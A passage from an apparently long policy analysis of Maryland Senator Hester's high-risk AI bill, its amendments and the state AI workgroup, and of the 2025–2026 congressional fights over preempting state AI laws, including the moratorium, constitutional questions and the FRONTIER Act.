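| Exempts four kinds of task, including preparatory ones | Drops those exemptions |
| Covers decisions to provide or deny something | Also covers its cost or terms |
| Sets a duty of reasonable care and presumes that companies following the rules have met it | Drops the duty and the presumption |
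| Presumes compliance if a system conforms to the federal risk framework | Drops the presumption |
| Lets developers withhold trade secrets, confidential information and anything that poses a security risk | Keeps an exemption for trade secrets, with extra steps to claim it |
| Lets a company refuse an appeal that is not in the consumer's "best interest" | Allows refusal only where an appeal would endanger life or safety |
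| Lets the attorney general offer time to fix violations, with no end date | Limits the chance to fix violations to the first year |

The amendments met most of EPIC's and Consumer Reports' objections but did much less for the AFL-CIO. Neither EPIC nor Consumer Reports mentioned independent audits or a new definition of "consumer" among the changes, so Dana might still have had no rights under the amended bill. The amendments made the bill worse for TechNet, which wanted a permanent 90-day period to fix violations and more protection for confidential information.

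Without the duty of care, the bill would mainly have helped people discover and prove discrimination, which existing civil rights law would still have prohibited. This was a large departure from the common design. In her written testimony for the same hearing, Hester still listed reasonable care first among the things her bill would achieve. Colorado dropped the same duty in 2026, but it did so after complaints that its law was too burdensome for businesses.

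### Another state's text or a stronger one

Hester had to choose between keeping the text of Virginia's bill and fixing it. She had good reasons to keep it. Virginia's legislature had just passed the bill, and many companies hire in both neighboring states, so nearly identical wording in Maryland would have spared them a second legal analysis.

But by starting from Virginia's bill, Hester would also have copied its defects. EPIC (2025) called that bill "problematic," with weak definitions that let companies opt out. Much of industry, including the main business groups, still opposed the text, even though it was more lenient than Colorado's act.

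The amendments kept some harmonization. They covered cost and terms and dropped the test of specific intent, which moved the bill's scope away from Virginia's and toward Colorado's. The two states already differed, so Maryland could not have matched both. Each side used Colorado as a standard when it helped their case. EPIC complained that Hester's definition of a substantial factor was narrower than Colorado's, while TechNet wanted her consumer disclosures to go no further than Colorado's.

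Maryland Delegate Lily Qi had taken a different approach with her own high-risk AI bill in the House. In *(Maryland) H.B. 1331*, EPIC praised her for avoiding many of the pitfalls in similar bills across the country. Like Hester's bill, Qi's did not become law, so better drafting alone was not enough. Virginia's governor vetoed the bill that Hester had followed, which left no Virginia law for Maryland to match. Hester had offered her amendments before the veto, which suggests that she made her choice on the merits of the text.

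### A workgroup instead

The Finance Committee apparently never voted on Senate Bill 936. LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, lists no action on it after its referral to the committee on February 3. The reasons are unclear. Business opposition and the size of the rewrite may both have contributed, and legislators also had an easier bill to consider.

That was House Bill 956, which created a state workgroup to study AI. Its sponsor was C.T. Wilson, the fourth Maryland legislator who had signed the December letter. The workgroup's subjects included the obligations of developers and deployers, and the use of AI in decisions that significantly affect people's livelihoods, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2025) on the bill. It would study much of what Hester had tried to regulate. The Senate passed the bill 42–0 on April 4, with Hester in favor,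 according to the Maryland Senate's *HB 956 Third Reading* (2025). Governor Wes Moore signed it on April 22, according to Plural Policy's *HB 956* (2025).

The Senate had added seats for civil rights, privacy and consumer groups and for the AFL-CIO Technology Institute after advocates complained that the House version had no public-interest seats. EPIC's *Maryland Legislature Passes AI Working Group Bill After Incorporating Civil Society Feedback* (2025) welcomed the change but warned that a study would not protect anyone unless it led to rules.

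The workgroup held no formal meetings between July 2025 and June 2026, according to the University of Maryland Center for Cyber, Health, and Hazard Strategies' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Implementation Workgroup Annual Report* (2026). It could not meet because the president of the Senate and the speaker of the House had not appointed its leaders. All six seats listed for Senate appointees were also vacant. The center's staff drafted bylaws and built a database of AI bills from every state. TechNet had called a workgroup the best first step, but this one produced no study, recommendations, or policy in its first year.

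Hester does not appear to have reintroduced the high-risk bill in 2026. The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of that session's AI bills as of March 26, includes six of hers, on chatbots, deepfakes and identity fraud, data brokers, AI in schools, a state AI partnership, and a tax credit for technology investors. None has a title about high-risk systems or consequential decisions. At least one of the six, the partnership bill, became law, as Chapter 633 of 2026.

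Hester's approach had changed by 2026, when she, like legislators in other states, was writing rules for particular uses of AI. In 2025 she had exempted many chatbots from Senate Bill 936. Her 2026 chatbot bill proposed safety and privacy protections for users, with extra protection for children under 13, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability*.

On September 22, 2026, Moore announced a set of AI principles centered on communities, workers and children. *Governor Moore Outlines AI Framework to Protect Marylanders* (Office of Governor Wes Moore, 2026) presents them as a response to the lack of federal guardrails. Moore said that residents deserved protection for their "rights, privacy, and dignity" (Wood, *Moore proposes AI rules to protect Marylanders, wading into national debate*, 2026). Those aims could support new rules on automated decisions,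 but they are too general to count as a promise of the notices, explanations and appeals in Hester's bill.

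## Whether states or Congress should set the rules

On May 13, 2025, three weeks after Maryland's governor signed the bill for a state AI workgroup, a US House committee took up a proposal to stop every state from enforcing its AI laws for ten years. The proposal was part of that year's federal budget bill. If it had passed, Hester's choice between Virginia's definitions and Colorado's would hardly have mattered, because Maryland could not have enforced a law based on either.

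### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium covered "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have passed such laws, but they could not have enforced them. Colorado's attorney general, for example, could not have used the 2024 act against a landlord whose software discriminated against tenants. Hester and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, wrote in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees* (2025) that the measure would also have blocked twenty states' laws on election deepfakes.

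Hester and Marcus also wrote that the moratorium would prohibit states from regulating AI "in any way" and would undo "literally every bit" of state privacy law. Both claims go too far. The proposal let states keep laws that facilitated AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), an analysis of a later federal bill, legal researcher Bullock adds that the moratorium spared laws of general application. A bank whose software turned away Black applicants would still have been subject to ordinary civil rights law, but not to state AI rules such as those requiring it to tell applicants about the software or assess it for bias in advance. Bullock agrees with Hester and Marcus's main complaint, that Congress offered essentially nothing in place of the state laws.

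### The case for preemption

A company usually trains an AI model once and sells it everywhere. If California regulates the training, people in Maryland get a model shaped by California's law, though they can't vote in California. A coalition of advocacy organizations made this argument to Congress on January 28, 2026, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*. The coalition warned that a few states could in effect set national standards, which would undermine democratic accountability.

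Its second argument was that companies pass the cost of complying with many different laws on to their customers, and that startups have more trouble bearing this cost than large firms do. The coalition gave no figures, but the differing definitions of "substantial factor" in Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut show that the complaint has merit.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, relied on Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce when he defended the House proposal to Privacy Daily, calling a "hodgepodge" of state rules a "bad outcome". Bullock opposes broad preemption but argues that a federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards with far more staff and expertise than a state agency. Illinois's new law on the most advanced models requires independent safety audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the law gives no state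 agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them.

The January coalition asked for much less than the House had proposed. It wanted Congress to preempt "certain" AI-specific laws for a limited time, leaving general laws and federal agencies in place. Congress could use that time to write a national framework. The time limit would avoid fixing policy for a decade in a field that changes every few months.

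But the coalition named no time limit and proposed no federal rules. Until Congress acted, companies would have had fewer state AI standards but no uniform one. A pause could also make a national law harder to pass, since companies that already had relief from state rules would have less reason to support a federal replacement.

### Hester's case for the states

Hester told Privacy Daily in May 2025 that states should be "laboratories of innovation" for governing AI. One state can try a rule, and others can learn from the result. Colorado's experience supports her view, since its legislature replaced the 2024 act within two years. If Congress had enacted the same design, correcting it would probably have taken much longer.

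The argument for state experiments is in tension with harmonization, because experiments require states to do different things, and companies complain about those differences. Hester answered that hundreds of state lawmakers from both parties already agreed on general principles for data privacy, transparency and cybersecurity. Shared principles leave room for experiments, but they do not give companies common definitions.

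After the moratorium failed, she also told Privacy Daily that states are "closest to our citizens and respond more quickly than the federal government." Hester and Marcus counted 31 states that enacted AI laws or resolutions in 2024, while Congress did very little. But acting early has not always protected people quickly, as Colorado's first act and Hester's own bill show.

Hester's best argument was that Congress was not offering a coherent federal law to replace the state laws. She made it with Gonzalez and other colleagues in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, an earlier and longer version of the article with Marcus. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, the R Street analyst who had challenged the Future of Privacy Forum over the state bills, had urged Congress to preempt what they called a "growing patchwork". Hester and her colleagues replied that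 this was a false choice, since the real alternatives were state laws or almost no AI law at all.

Frazier and Thierer had also warned that state rules could make the United States lose its lead over China. Gonzalez and colleagues replied that the two countries were building much the same models and would end up roughly level whatever the states did. They added that the cost of regulation was "trivial for trillion dollar companies". That may be true of Google or Meta, but it does not address the point about startups.

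### The constitutional question

Hester and Marcus called the moratorium "likely at odds with the 10th Amendment", which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. This is weak as a general objection, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, which plainly includes software sold across the country. Congress can therefore override state rules on what private companies do. Hester and Marcus mentioned the commerce argument only in a parenthesis, where they predicted "years of lawsuits".

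A narrower and stronger objection is that Congress may regulate companies but may not order state legislatures to pass laws or refrain from passing them. Lawyers call this the anti-commandeering rule. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court applied it to strike down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court explained that a valid preemption law must rest on one of Congress's powers and, in substance, regulate private actors.

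The phrase "no state may enforce" does not settle whether a law passes that test. The Court gave the example of a 1978 act that forbids states to regulate airline fares. Although the act is addressed to states, it gives airlines a right to set fares free of state control. Supporters of the moratorium could have said that it gave AI companies a similar right. Opponents could have replied that Congress had adopted no policy for those companies and was merely telling states not to regulate them. Senator Ted Cruz said his model was a moratorium on internet taxes that Congress passed in 1998. No court ruled on the AI moratorium, because it never became law.

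Hester's argument would have been stronger if applied to rules for a state's own agencies, such as Maryland's 2024 law on government AI. State lawmakers who wrote to Congress in June 2025 listed rules on government purchases of technology among those at risk, according to the National Law Review's *State Lawmakers Oppose Proposed 10 Year Freeze on AI Laws + Regulations* (2025). A federal ban on enforcing such rules would interfere with how a state runs itself, so it is harder to describe as regulating private companies.

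The Senate Commerce Committee's version instead made certain federal funds conditional on a state agreeing not to regulate AI (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *What's Next for State AI Regulation*, 2025). A state could have refused the money and kept its laws, so the objection to federal commands would have been weaker.

### The members' letters

When Hester spoke to Privacy Daily on May 13, members of the working group were preparing an open letter against the moratorium. She was approaching Republicans who had signed the December 2024 letter, a group that included Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and legislators from Kentucky, Alaska and Montana.

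Six days later the legal website Lawfare published her article with Marcus. They had adapted it from the open letter by Gonzalez and colleagues, which first appeared in Marcus's newsletter. Eight state legislators signed the letter: Hester, the six other Democrats on the steering committee, and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat. None of the committee's three Republicans signed it.

The subject, timing and names suggest that this was the letter Hester had described, published without the Republicans she had hoped for. But neither version mentions the working group, and she may have meant a different letter. The tone would not have helped her recruit Republicans. The letter accused "Big Tech" of trying to shut the states down and named Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm it described as close to President Trump, among the companies lobbying for national rules.

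Capriglione nevertheless opposed the moratorium. At a conference in Washington on June 3, he called it "just too big of a hammer to wield" and complained that Congress was not offering its own solution, as Whitford (2025) reported in *Congress faces opposition from US state lawmakers to moratorium on AI laws*. Michelle Maldonado, the Virginia Democrat on the steering committee, raised a Tenth Amendment concern there that Capriglione and Kirk Cullimore, a Republican state senator from Utah, shared. Cullimore thought the moratorium would confuse businesses because he expected judges to disagree about which state laws it covered. Capriglione also took his objections directly to Senator John Cornyn and to Cruz's staff.

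On the day of the conference, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states sent Congress a letter against the moratorium. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* reports that Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, led the letter and that several advocacy groups organized it. This was the kind of bipartisan opposition Hester had been seeking, but the working group was not among the named organizers. Maldonado signed the letter, but it is unclear whether Hester did.

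### The Senate vote

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Negotiators had already shortened it from ten years to five. Cruz had reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she withdrew, saying the language was not acceptable to the people who most needed protection. She was concerned about children's safety online and the rights of musicians and other artists.

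The 99 to 1 vote overstates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the provision, and the senators who voted to remove it included Cruz and Rounds, who both favored a moratorium. Rounds told Privacy Daily that the final text was "simply not workable" and that he wanted Senate committees to work out a long-term solution with industry.

Hester said the moratorium would have affected state laws on privacy, cybersecurity, energy and health care, and called it "a huge risk to consumer safety". State lawmakers and 40 state attorneys general added to the pressure on senators, but the immediate cause of the defeat was the failed deal. No account of those last days connects Blackburn's decision to the letter Hester had signed.

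### Preemption after the moratorium

Supporters of preemption soon tried other approaches. House Republicans failed to add the moratorium to the annual defense bill, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. On December 11, 2025, President Trump then signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would not override states' zoning laws or their rules for their own use of AI.

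In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more limited proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how businesses used AI after its release.

On June 16, Hester signed a letter against the preemption clause, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Maroney, Rodriguez and Gonzalez from the steering committee also signed. This time the effort was clearly bipartisan, and Guffey signed again. Of the signers, 51 had also signed the June 2025 letter, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

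The signers argued that the clause would override state laws without "a federal framework to replace current state protections". This is only partly accurate, because the draft would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors. But those duties concerned catastrophic risks and would not have replaced state laws on discrimination, privacy or copyright, which the signers feared courts would find preempted.

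Hester's Senate Bill 936 shows why they were worried. Under the draft, Maryland could have required an employer to explain how hiring software affected a decision. A rule requiring the software's developer to document its pre-release testing would have been harder to classify, because it concerns both development and sale. Bullock found that no existing preemption law used the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had little precedent.

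Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the main targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, and their protections for minors.

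The bill was still before a House committee in late 2026, with Democrats due to take over the House in January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that no federal statute had preempted state AI laws as of November 29. The Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. On November 19, Trahan had called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

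### Harmonization or a federal law

Both sides start from the complaint that state laws form a patchwork. Maroney and Hester wanted states to use common definitions because companies disliked the patchwork. Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, praised it for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

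Congress can make rules uniform more effectively than a multistate group can, because a federal statute binds every state and the group can only persuade them. The case for leaving the rules to states depends on also valuing something else, such as local control or the chance to correct mistakes.

A federal floor would be a compromise between the two aims. Companies would have one set of minimum duties, and states could add to them. In May 2025 Tom Kemp, the head of California's privacy agency, urged Congress to keep to that approach. A floor would not end the patchwork of state laws, because states could go beyond the minimum in different ways. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law was "more protective" than the federal minimum, and a law with stricter audits but weaker reporting rules could be judged either way.

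Hester has not rejected federal legislation altogether. In their letter, she, Gonzalez and Marcus welcomed the idea of a comprehensive federal privacy or AI law "with teeth", although they thought one unlikely. The Lawfare version omits that passage. The June 2026 letter offered to help with "thoughtful national policy". Both letters are joint statements, and neither makes clear whether she would let a strong federal law override a stricter Maryland law.

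She also does not appear to have taken a public position on the FRONTIER Act or on Trahan's proposed floor. Her objections to the 2025 moratorium apply much less to the act, since it pairs preemption with federal duties and leaves most of the issues she works on to the states. Maryland could still protect children who use chatbots and require employers to explain automated decisions.
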